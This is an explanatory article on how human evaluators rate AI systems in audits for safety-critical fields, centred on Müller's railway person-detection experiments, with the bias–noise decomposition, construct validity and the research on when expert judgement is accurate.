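# Human judgement as an instrument for auditing AI in safety-critical domains

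## What does it mean to use human judgement to measure an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system meets a stated requirement. In medicine, transport and other fields where a mistake can injure or kill, auditors often rely on people to look at what the system did, score it and explain the score.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) set up a small version of such an audit. Volunteers saw sequences of ten still images in which people stood, walked or lay near railway tracks. Next to each image was a copy with red ellipses highlighting the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller made the highlights by hand, without using a real AI, to control exactly which mistakes appeared. Some people had no highlight (a *miss*), and some highlights covered objects (a *false alarm*). The volunteers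 answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence. Then they wrote down their reasons.

A person who scores or judges an AI system's outputs for an audit, as these volunteers did, is an *evaluator* or *rater*. The scores are evidence for the audit, but a 70 on Müller's slider is neither a pass nor a fail until somebody has stated what the system must achieve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, separates evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes standards for AI systems, which set out what a system must do, from standards for audits,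 which set out how to examine it. Most of the difficulties with human ratings concern standards for audits, though a vague standard for the system makes them much worse.

### Why audits need people

In the railway case, a computer can do the scoring by comparing the detector's highlights with a list of where the people are and counting the misses and false alarms. But someone must first draw up the list and make decisions that can't be settled by looking at the images. They have to decide whether an umbrella is part of the person holding it, and whether the detector has failed if it loses someone for two images out of ten. They also have to decide whether a miss and a false alarm should count equally, since a miss can end in a fatal collision, while a false alarm may only make the train brake and run late.

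*A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker et al., 2022) makes the same point formally. A lead expert receives solutions to a task, some from an AI and some from another human expert, without knowing which is which, and accepts or rejects each one under written approval guidelines. The AI's performance is measured as its acceptance rate divided by the human's. If the lead expert accepts an answer exactly when it matches the label a human expert gave earlier, the human's acceptance rate is 1 and the ratio equals ordinary classification accuracy. This "automatic" accuracy figure is therefore a special case of expert judgement, with the judging done in advance.

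Other properties have no list to compare against. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that many of the things people want to know about generative AI are abstract and their meaning is disputed. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators must first narrow that broad idea to an explicit definition, for instance a count of certain linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. They can write guidelines and choose annotators only after that. The choice of annotators matters because sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned and paid crowdworkers bring different knowledge and experience to the task. On this account, the annotators and their guidelines are part of the measuring instrument. If the chosen patterns leave out common slurs, the definition is at fault,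 and training the annotators further will not fix it.

Mental health is harder still, because no biological test can show whether a reply to a frightened person is good. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, notes that assessment in this field has to rest on what patients report, what clinicians observe and what experts agree on, since biological tests mostly serve to rule out other explanations.

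AI evaluation has relied heavily on technical scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and 15% combined the two.

### What a rating measures

A *construct* is the property that an auditor wants a rating to capture, such as detection accuracy or potential for harm. The term comes from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses it for an attribute, such as anxiety, that nobody observes directly but that psychologists assume affects test performance. A *criterion* is an independent standard for checking a judgement, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

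Ratings are *reliable* to the degree that they repeat across evaluators and occasions, and *valid* to the degree that they reflect only the construct they are meant to measure. They can easily have one quality without the other when a single word covers several constructs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, splits "success" into whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. An evaluator may judge these three with very different accuracy, and a single success score hides the difference.

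Müller's slider has this problem. The volunteers had learned from an instruction video that the AI's sole task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, yet where the missed people were in relation to the tracks affected the ratings most. Such ratings could be identical from one week to the next and still mix two constructs, accuracy and danger. *Measurement Without Validity* lists a check that would expose this, called discriminant evidence. A measure should not correlate with things that are conceptually unrelated to its construct, so a rating of detection alone should not fall because an equally visible person is standing a few metres nearer the rails.

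A check against a criterion is more direct, if the criterion is good. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether a detail in a patient's drawings indicates "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The drawing may be just as good a sign of rigidity as the blotter, so it is arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard and the drawing as the thing being tested. Similarly, before an AI audit uses an expert's verdict as a criterion, someone has to show that this expert's judgements track the construct on this kind of case.

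### Bias, noise and agreement

Errors of judgement have two components. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, and *noise* is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. They combine by a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the bias is the average error, and the squared noise is the average squared distance of the individual errors from that average. The identity holds because each error is the bias *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations sum to zero, so averaging the squares removes the middle term and leaves the squared bias plus the squared noise.

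Suppose a detector found 60 of the 100 people in a set of images, and five evaluators estimate the percentage it found as 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. Their errors are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which average to a bias of 20. The mean squared error is 450, of which 400 is squared bias and 50 is squared noise. All five members of a second panel answer 80. Their noise is zero, but their mean squared error is still 400 because every answer is 20 points too high. A third panel answers 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Its members disagree the most, but their average is exactly right, so their bias is zero and their mean squared error is 200, half that of the unanimous panel.

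If *n* evaluators judge independently, the expected squared error of their average is bias² + noise²/*n*. Adding evaluators therefore reduces the error from noise but not from bias, so the average judgement of a hundred people who share a misconception will be very stable but wrong.

In practice the auditor often does not know that the right answer is 60. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on noise, compares this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see whether the shots are scattered, but cannot tell a tight cluster in the centre from one off to the side. An organisation can thus measure its noise without knowing any correct answers, by giving the same cases to several people who do the same job. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*,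 Kahneman described to Nesterak such a *noise audit* at an insurance company. Executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on identical cases, but they differed by about 55%. Noise audits are useful and inexpensive, but they cannot detect an error that all the judges share. Agreement statistics, the usual proof of quality for human ratings, have the same limitation.

### Checkable, outcome and standards questions

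How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the judgement against the right answer. The answer to a *checkable question* is available now, the answer to an *outcome question* appears only later, and the answer to a *standards question* depends on which norm the auditor adopts. All three kinds of question arise in every field, often about the same system.

| | Checkable | Outcome | Standards |
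|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Did the detector mark the person on the platform? | Do trains with the detector have fewer collisions over the following years? | How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss? |
| Medicine | Did the system correctly analyse a specimen whose contents the examiner knows? | Did the system's treatment advice leave the patient healthier? | How much risk to a diabetic patient is relief from acute pain worth? |
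| Mental health | Did the reply include the number of a crisis line? | Did the user's condition improve or worsen over the next months? | How directive should a chatbot be with someone who mentions suicide? |

Cronbach and Meehl similarly divided psychological tests into cases where the criterion is available at the time of the test, cases where it becomes available later, and cases where no available criterion is fully adequate. The last case corresponds only loosely to standards questions. A psychologist who lacks a criterion for anxiety still supposes that the patient either is or isn't anxious, whereas a standards question may have no factual answer until someone has chosen the norm.

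The word "reliable" changes meaning across the columns. For a checkable question, a reliable evaluator gets the answer right, and if two evaluators disagree, at least one is wrong. The auditor can also test the evaluators. Saralajew and colleagues suggest slipping in tasks with known solutions to see whether the lead expert follows the approval rules. They add that a lead expert need not be able to do the task, only to check the result, however slowly. Biologists, for example, ran slow experiments to confirm the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicted.

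A rating that answers an outcome question is a forecast. It is reliable if the replies or recommendations that evaluators scored as dangerous lead to harm more often than the others do. Agreement among evaluators is weak evidence of this. The auditor also cannot assume that clinical training makes the forecasts reliable. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Predicting what patients will do is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply, but an evaluator who reads one reply to a stranger has, if anything, less information.

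On a standards question, reliability can only mean that evaluators apply a stated norm consistently. If the auditor hasn't stated one, a wide spread of scores may contain no error. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is by definition *unwanted* variability, and that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. Two psychiatrists who differ on how firmly a chatbot should steer a user towards emergency care may each be applying a coherent view of good practice. Averaging their scores produces a number that matches neither view, and the error identity does not apply because it needs a true value to measure errors from. Once the auditor writes the norm down, much of the question becomes a check on whether the reply complied with it. The dispute is then about the rule, which other people can see and argue about.

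An evaluator who is asked "How well has the AI done its job?" might consider whether the AI highlighted everyone, whether the misses would have led to a collision, or how forgiving to be about a half-hidden figure in the distance. We cannot tell from a score of 45 which of these the evaluator had in mind.

### Evaluating, supervising and labelling

The subject here is the *evaluator*, who examines an AI system's performance, before or after release, to reach a finding about it. People also judge AI systems as *operators*, who supervise a system in live use and can step in, and as *labellers*, who mark up data from which a system learns. People often quote research on one of these roles as if it applied to another.

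The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these roles. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, complain that it covers both people who supply labels or corrections to a system that makes the decisions and people who make the decisions themselves with a system's help. A physician who decides what to prescribe after an AI warns that oral steroids may be unwise for a diabetic patient belongs to the second group, but neither group is auditing the system.

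The EU's AI Act treats supervision and labelling separately. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Commission's *Article 10* page includes labelling in the rules for managing training, validation and testing data. Neither set of duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

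An operator faces one case at a time and has to act on it, while an evaluator usually looks at a collection of finished cases, can often go back over them, and does not have to act on them. Müller cites a study in which a detector's mistakes made people perform worse without lowering their trust in the detector, so we cannot infer how people would rate a system from how well they work with it alone.

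Labelling is harder to separate from measurement, because one set of ratings can serve both purposes. Jafari and colleagues describe how developers use human judgements to train models and safety filters, and also as the standard against which benchmarks measure performance. If the same experts, or experts with the same training, supply the judgements for both uses, a bias they share will enter both the system and the standard, and the audit will not detect it.

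## What do people respond to when they rate a safety-critical AI?

The scores that Müller's volunteers gave the simulated person detector were only loosely related to its errors. They depended mostly on how much danger the missed person was in.

Each of the three experiments had 33 new volunteers from a university participant pool in Dresden, with an average age of about 28. Each volunteer rated 48 of the ten-image sequences on the 0–100 slider. Most of the scenes came from *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), an image collection in which people cross the tracks of a shunting yard, lie on them or stand around in groups. The others show ordinary passengers at stations. The instruction video explained that volunteers should not assess danger and that the AI should find everyone without mistaking objects for people.

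### Hard-to-see and obvious misses

In a third of the sequences in Experiment 1, the simulated AI highlighted everyone. In another third, it missed someone who was hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, half hidden or in an unusual posture. In the remaining third, it missed someone in plain view. Müller grouped the scenes into sets of three similar ones, such as three different people lying on the tracks, and varied which scene got which treatment from volunteer to volunteer, so that no treatment got the easier scenes.

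The volunteers gave whole sequences an average rating of 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 for hard-to-see misses and 53.9 for obvious misses. When the AI made a mistake, these ratings were lower than the average of the same volunteers' single-image ratings. Missing anyone at all accounted for 28.8 of the 41.1 points between perfect detection and an obvious miss. The volunteers made some allowance for difficulty, but they still took off about 25 points when a missed person was barely visible.

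Raters paid much less attention to how long the AI missed someone. The average score was 68.9 when it missed a person in two of the ten images and 55.5 when it missed them in three. The score fell no further for longer lapses, averaging 56.1 for four to nine images and 57.8 for all ten. An AI that never found the person therefore scored no worse than one that missed them in three images, despite making more than three times as many errors. A train that combines several images could also compensate for a short lapse, but not for a person it never detects. However, the short and long lapses came from different scenes, so milder scenes may have raised the scores for the long ones.

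The number of people in the scene also affected the scores. A hard-to-see miss scored 57.4 when the missed person was the only one present and 75.9 when five to seven people were there, which makes sense if the volunteers considered the proportion of people missed. But the score fell to 58.7 with eight or more people. Müller attributes the drop to the choice of scenes, since the large groups tended to be in danger, for example when crossing the tracks.

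### Where the missed person was

Müller sorted the missed people by their distance from the train and by whether they were inside the train's profile, the space a passing train would sweep through. "Close" is under 40 metres and "far" is over 80. The average ratings were as follows.

| Position of the missed person | Exp. 1, hard to see | Exp. 1, obvious | Exp. 2, miss | Exp. 3, miss | Exp. 3, miss plus false alarm |
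|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the tracks, close | 36.3 | 44.9 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| On the tracks, medium | 56.9 | 45.7 (medium and far together) | 53.4 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| On the tracks, far | 62.3 | | 56.6 | 67.7 | 60.5 |
| Off the tracks, close | 68.6 | 63.7 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Off the tracks, medium | 76.5 | 66.9 (medium and far together) | 77.8 | 82.0 | 74.1 |
| Off the tracks, far | 81.9 | | 80.1 | 84.9 | 79.2 |

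For hard-to-see misses in Experiment 1, position changed the rating by 45.6 points, from 81.9 to 36.3, which is more than the gap between perfect detection and an obvious miss. Position was the strongest influence Müller measured and the image feature that volunteers mentioned most in their written reasons.

The 45.6-point difference probably overstates the effect of danger alone. A distant person also looks tiny in the image, which makes the miss seem more forgivable as well as less dangerous. The obvious misses give a cleaner comparison because everyone in them was clearly visible. Among these, distance made no significant difference, but misses scored about 45 when the person was on the tracks and about 65 when the person was off them. This 20-point difference is a more cautious estimate of the effect of being in the train's path, and it is still large given that the volunteers had learned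 the AI could not assess this.

### False alarms, and two errors at once

Experiment 2 replaced the obvious misses with false alarms. The AI highlighted every person but also one object, such as a safety vest, a poster with people on it or a piece of railway equipment. These sequences scored 78.8, against 65.3 for misses and 95.1 for perfect detection.

Earlier research often found that false alarms harmed people's trust in automation, and their performance with it, more than misses did. But most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, whereas Müller's volunteers could see every error. Position may also help explain why the results differ. Almost all the false alarms were off the tracks, so the fair comparison is with missed people who were also off the tracks. When the person or object was close to the train, misses scored 68.5 and false alarms 77.8. At medium distance the scores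 were 77.8 and 78.6, and far away they were 80.1 and 81.8, but neither difference was significant. So people rated a miss that posed little danger about the same as a false alarm.

Experiment 3 put both errors into the same sequences. Perfect detection scored 95.8, a miss alone 71.5 and a miss plus a false alarm 65.1. Whether the penalties add up can be worked out from the averages:

- cost of a miss (Experiment 3): 95.8 − 71.5 = 24.3
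- cost of a false alarm (Experiment 2): 95.1 − 78.8 = 16.3
- expected score for both, if the costs add up: 95.8 − 24.3 − 16.3 = 55.2

The actual score was about ten points higher than the separate penalties would predict, because the false alarm lowered it by only 6.4 further points. Müller reports a penalty of 21.2 points for a false alarm in Experiment 2, but that figure is the score of 78.8 subtracted from 100, and even perfect detection scored below 100. After correcting for this, the combined penalty is still smaller than the sum of the separate penalties, but by less than the paper implies.

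This discount could distort a comparison between systems. Suppose two detectors each process two sequences and each make one miss and one false alarm. The first makes both errors in the same sequence and handles the other perfectly, so its average rating is (65.1 + 95.8) / 2 = 80.5. The second makes one error in each sequence. If a false alarm lowers the rating by the same 16.3 points as before, its average is (71.5 + 79.5) / 2 = 75.5. The first detector is therefore rated five points higher, even though both made the same number of errors.

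The discount also seems to depend on how much danger the missed person was in. When the person was off the tracks and close to the train, adding a false alarm lowered the score by 10 points. When the person was on the tracks, it lowered the score by 2.8 points at close distance and 0.3 points at medium distance. Müller did not test this pattern, and the figures for people far away on the tracks do not fit it well. But it would make sense if evaluators were thinking about a collision, because a wrongly highlighted poster hardly matters when the train is about to hit someone.

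People may rate a miss more leniently when the other errors in an experiment are worse, although Müller concludes that the other errors did not affect these ratings. The same hard-to-see misses scored 66.2 and 65.3 in the first two experiments and 71.5 in the third, where the alternative was a miss and a false alarm together. A rough *t*-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives about 2.3 for the difference from Experiment 2 and 1.8 for the difference from Experiment 1, which is borderline. If the effect is real, scores from separate batches of cases are not strictly comparable.

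### A broader question than the assigned one

Müller asked evaluators, in effect, whether the AI had detected the people, but their ratings look more like judgements of whether someone would be hurt. Müller writes that evaluators "might shift the task definition" from the subtask of detecting people to the larger task of avoiding collisions.

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) described *substitution*, in which people replace a question with one that is easier to answer. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) applies the idea to the railway ratings. The fit is slightly odd, because counting highlights is not hard. But raters presumably think of a train heading towards somebody before they count, and that thought is difficult to set aside. Müller points out that human vision does not separate detecting an object from understanding what it means, whereas engineers treat these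 as separate tasks in a computer vision system.

People's expectations of machines may be another reason. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants expected an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. Someone with this expectation could easily assume that a system good at spotting people also has some sense of which people matter.

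The volunteers may not have misunderstood the task, however. The instruction video introduced the research as a study of how people evaluate the *safety* of AI systems. It then explained that the AI could not assess danger, but it did not rule out considering danger when scoring the AI. A volunteer could accept this explanation and still think that a detector does its job badly when it overlooks the one person who is about to die. The experiments cannot show whether volunteers misunderstood the instructions or applied this standard knowingly. An auditor would need to know, because clearer instructions should correct a misunderstanding but may not change what volunteers believe a good detector should do.

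### Does the substitution spoil the audit?

When people test a detector alone, their scores should not depend on how dangerous each miss would be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how engineers can assess performance and danger separately, using an aircraft system that has to recognise a particular airport sign during taxiing. Each response to an image of the sign counts as a hit or a miss, regardless of how much danger the aircraft is in. A separate analysis of the whole system works out what a failure to confirm the sign could lead to and sets a target for how rare such failures must be, in this case 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If human evaluators had already lowered the component's score for the more dangerous misses, danger would be counted twice, to an unknown extent.

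Ratings that partly reflect danger also depend heavily on which scenes the auditor picks. Suppose a detector makes only hard-to-see misses. Based on the averages from Experiment 1, its average rating would be 59.1 if half of the missed people were close by on the tracks and half were far away and off them. If only a tenth were on the tracks, it would be 77.3. A developer could therefore improve the score considerably by testing at quiet stations, even if the detector missed just as many people.

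Evaluators may even approve of some errors. Several volunteers wrote that the AI should have highlighted objects that were dangerous or could contain a person, such as a pram on the tracks. Under the instructions, a highlight on an empty pram is a false alarm. An evaluator who approves of it will not report it as an error, so the auditor will not learn that the detector mistakes prams for people.

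The opposing argument is that errors should be weighted by what the detector is for. The project safe.trAIn (2025), which develops perception systems for driverless regional trains, names the person on the track as one of two safety objectives for such a system. An error count gives a missed passenger on a distant platform the same weight as a missed child between the rails. This is also a choice of weights, and few people would defend it for a train. If two detectors each miss ten people in a hundred, but one misses only people on the tracks, their error counts are equal. An audit of the whole train should still tell them apart, as the volunteers' ratings do.

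But if an audit's score is meant to reflect danger, the raters also need to judge danger well, and the volunteers judged it crudely, relying almost entirely on position. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 German train drivers about the risk of collision in 15 images and collected 11,741 statements. The drivers considered position too, along with what people were doing, whether they had noticed the train, what they seemed to intend, the train's speed, the weather and the fencing. Such cues can reverse a judgement based on position. A car on a level crossing may be gone by the time the train arrives, while a car further off that is approaching at speed may not stop. Müller and Schmidt did not analyse the drivers' numerical risk ratings, because risk depends on things that a still image does not show, and one image could get any score from 1 to 10 depending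 on what a driver assumed.

The railway ratings are therefore unsuitable as a component test, because perceived danger influences them too much, and as a system test, because the raters know too little about the actual danger. An auditor who wants both tests can record each miss with the position of the person missed, then apply written weights. Other people can then inspect the weights and object to them, which they cannot do when evaluators weigh the misses mentally.

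A later experiment further weakens the case for tolerance. Müller and Klausing had 59 lay volunteers rate a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. With each decision, the volunteers saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI is probably using any feature that all five share with the classified image, and ignoring any feature that varies. A good danger classifier should use a person's distance from the tracks and ignore the scenery, because one that relies on scenery may fail at another station. The instruction video had warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI could handle other images.

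The volunteers gave higher ratings when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same across the five images (60.1, against 48.5 when it varied). The same was true of the direction the person faced and the person's action. Keeping the background the same made no significant difference (55.0, against 53.6). Of the 59 volunteers, 40 showed no clear preference about the background, 5 preferred it to vary, and 14 preferred it to stay the same, which is worrying. When the distance varied, the volunteers as a group even rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suggest that people asked themselves which features matter for danger rather than which features the AI was using. In this case, a wise system-level auditor would not substitute the first question for the second, because doing so hid the flaw that the explanations were meant to expose.

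Even when evaluators are asked to judge danger, their ratings can depend on something other than the AI's reasoning. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports a similar study in which 33 lay volunteers first said whether the AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" was right and then rated its performance. As in the other studies, they were strict about people's relation to the tracks. Explanation images that fitted the scene closely scored 62.8, images with the wrong action 56.6, and images in which the relation to the tracks varied 39.9. But whether the volunteer agreed with the verdict affected ratings more. With closely fitting images, the AI scored 90.8 when it called a scene dangerous and the volunteer agreed, and 40.7 when the volunteer disagreed. The instructions allowed volunteers to weigh the correctness of the verdict, so they were not wrong to do this.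 But a score of 90 mainly shows that the evaluator would have made the same decision, which is useful only if the evaluator is good at recognising danger.

### Judging errors by one's own eyes

The volunteers in Experiment 1 rated obvious misses 12.3 points lower than hard-to-see ones. One explanation is that people use their own eyesight as a guide to what an AI ought to see, and forgive it for missing what they would have overlooked themselves. Müller calls this the cognitive anthropomorphism hypothesis and mentions two other explanations. The first is that people who are hard to see are often further away, so the train might still have time to brake. The second is that they tend to appear early in a sequence, before they or the train have come closer. Missing them can therefore look like late detection, whereas an obvious miss often means that the AI has lost somebody it had already detected.

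The position table allows a partial check of the first rival explanation. If danger alone explained the ratings, obvious and hard-to-see misses should score the same among people in the same position. But in three of the four positions that can be compared, obvious misses scored about 5 to 14 points lower. For people close by on the tracks, the order is reversed, with 44.9 for obvious misses and 36.3 for hard-to-see ones. Müller did not test these differences, and each rests on a handful of scenes, but they suggest that raters stop making allowances for difficulty where the danger is greatest.

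Judging an AI system by one's own perception can mislead, because the things that are difficult for people may not be the things that are difficult for the system. A human lookout who overlooks someone in plain daylight will probably do worse at dusk, but the same inference is much weaker for a machine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises two relevant findings, both about language models. Vafa and colleagues found that people can predict how a human will do on one task from how that human did on another, but predict poorly when the performer is a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a task's difficulty for humans to match its difficulty for language models, even where it does not.

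How far this affects behaviour is less clear. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones. This difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

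This only partly conflicts with Müller's result. The bidders were prospective users who had money at stake and saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding. On a questionnaire, the same participants' expectations of AI did differ significantly according to whether it had failed on easy or hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people gave lower estimates of an AI's accuracy after it failed on easy tasks. Perhaps obvious errors change what people say about a system, which is what an audit's ratings record, more than what they will pay for it.

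### How far the results carry

The pattern of ratings was very stable across the three experiments, but all three used the same 48 scenes with different highlights. They show that new volunteers respond to these scenes in the same way, but other scenes might produce different numbers. Müller also did not vary position independently of the person's size, posture and surroundings. All of these came with the scene, and some combinations were rare. The direction of the position effect is hard to doubt, because the effect was large and the result was similar when the AI's task was to judge danger, but the exact figures are less certain.

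Making the errors by hand let Müller place different errors on the same images, which a real detector would not have allowed. But a real detector also gives a confidence level, and its highlights may be ragged or spill into the background, whereas Müller's AI either found a person or did not. After a preview and two further viewings, the volunteers also knew where everybody was, so the experiments show how people weigh errors they have noticed, but not how many they would notice.

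The largest gap is that the raters in Müller's study and both later ones were all laypeople. The experiments belong to a project that the German Federal Railway Authority funds from 2024 to 2026. TU Dresden (2023) describes the project as a collaboration with AI and railway experts, but no replication with such experts appears to have been published. Müller expects the two groups to differ. AI specialists might base their ratings more on what the detector can do, while railway specialists might give danger even more weight than the volunteers did. The interviews with train drivers make the guess about railway specialists plausible, though the drivers judged scenes and did not rate an AI.

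## When is expert judgement accurate?

Müller's volunteers had no special knowledge of trains or computer vision. Hiring experts could make the judgements more accurate, but credentials alone are not enough. Much depends on what the experts have had the chance to learn from their work.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Gary Klein spent his career studying fire commanders, nurses and other professionals whose intuitions he mostly admired, while Daniel Kahneman's career was in documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements and found surprisingly few. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory that supplies the answer.

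For expert judgement to be accurate, the environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to whatever the expert is judging, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein call an environment with such cues "high-validity". This sense of "validity" is different from the validity of a rating.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

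Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected patients and made his hunches come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

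*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes researchers' opposite conclusions about experts to differences between the tasks they studied. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the paper found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Most of the professions in the second group involve predicting what people will do.

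Nurses, physicians and financial auditors appeared on both the list of professions with good expert judgement and the list of those with poor judgement. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. It matters for AI audits because an evaluator may be skilled at only some of the tasks their job title covers. A train driver may be excellent at judging whether a car will clear a level crossing in time but unable to predict whether a detector that missed the car will miss it again at dusk.

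### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the people had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage was especially large for tasks as different as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

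These results don't show that clinicians are incompetent. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas were often wrong too, only less often, and that none of the studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues where they exist. Formulas have the advantage when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect a faint regularity and a formula applies it the same way every time.

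An experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients, whom others had diagnosed independently, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that imitated the clinician's judgements by weighting the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation was only a simplified version of one clinician's own method, so it must have been more accurate because it removed the noise in that clinician's judgements.

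### The lens model

Researchers can separate the influences on a judge's accuracy with the *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In one study of this type, physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would live. The features of the slides are the cues, and the number of months the patient actually lived is the criterion. The researcher fits one linear equation that predicts the criterion from the cues, and another that predicts the physician's judgement from the same cues. Accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgements and the criterion, is then:

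accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- *G* is the match between the judge's use of the cues and their true weights. Formally, it is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.
- *Rₑ* is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the first equation's predictions correlate with the real outcomes.
- *Rₛ* is the judge's consistency, or how closely the second equation's predictions correlate with the actual judgements.
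- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for instance, the judge makes good use of a cue that the researcher left out.

The formula follows from splitting both the outcome and the judgement into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, so they contribute G·Rₑ·Rₛ to the correlation. The remainders contribute the second term. There are no other terms because the remainder of a linear regression is uncorrelated with the cues.

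Accuracy can be modest even when cue weighting, predictability and consistency are all fairly high. Suppose an evaluator weighs the cues almost correctly (G = 0.9), the outcome is fairly predictable (Rₑ = 0.8), the evaluator is reasonably consistent (Rₛ = 0.7), and C is zero. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. If judgements and outcomes both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.50 means that an evaluator comparing two cases will pick the worse one about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. If predictability were only 0.3, the same evaluator's accuracy would be 0.19, and even a flawless evaluator could not exceed 0.3 without cues that the equation leaves out.

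These figures are fairly close to measured ones. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.55, with averages of 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ and 0.80 for Rₛ. Replacing each judge with an equation that imitates the judge, as Goldberg did, sets Rₛ to 1, which would have raised the average accuracy to 0.64.

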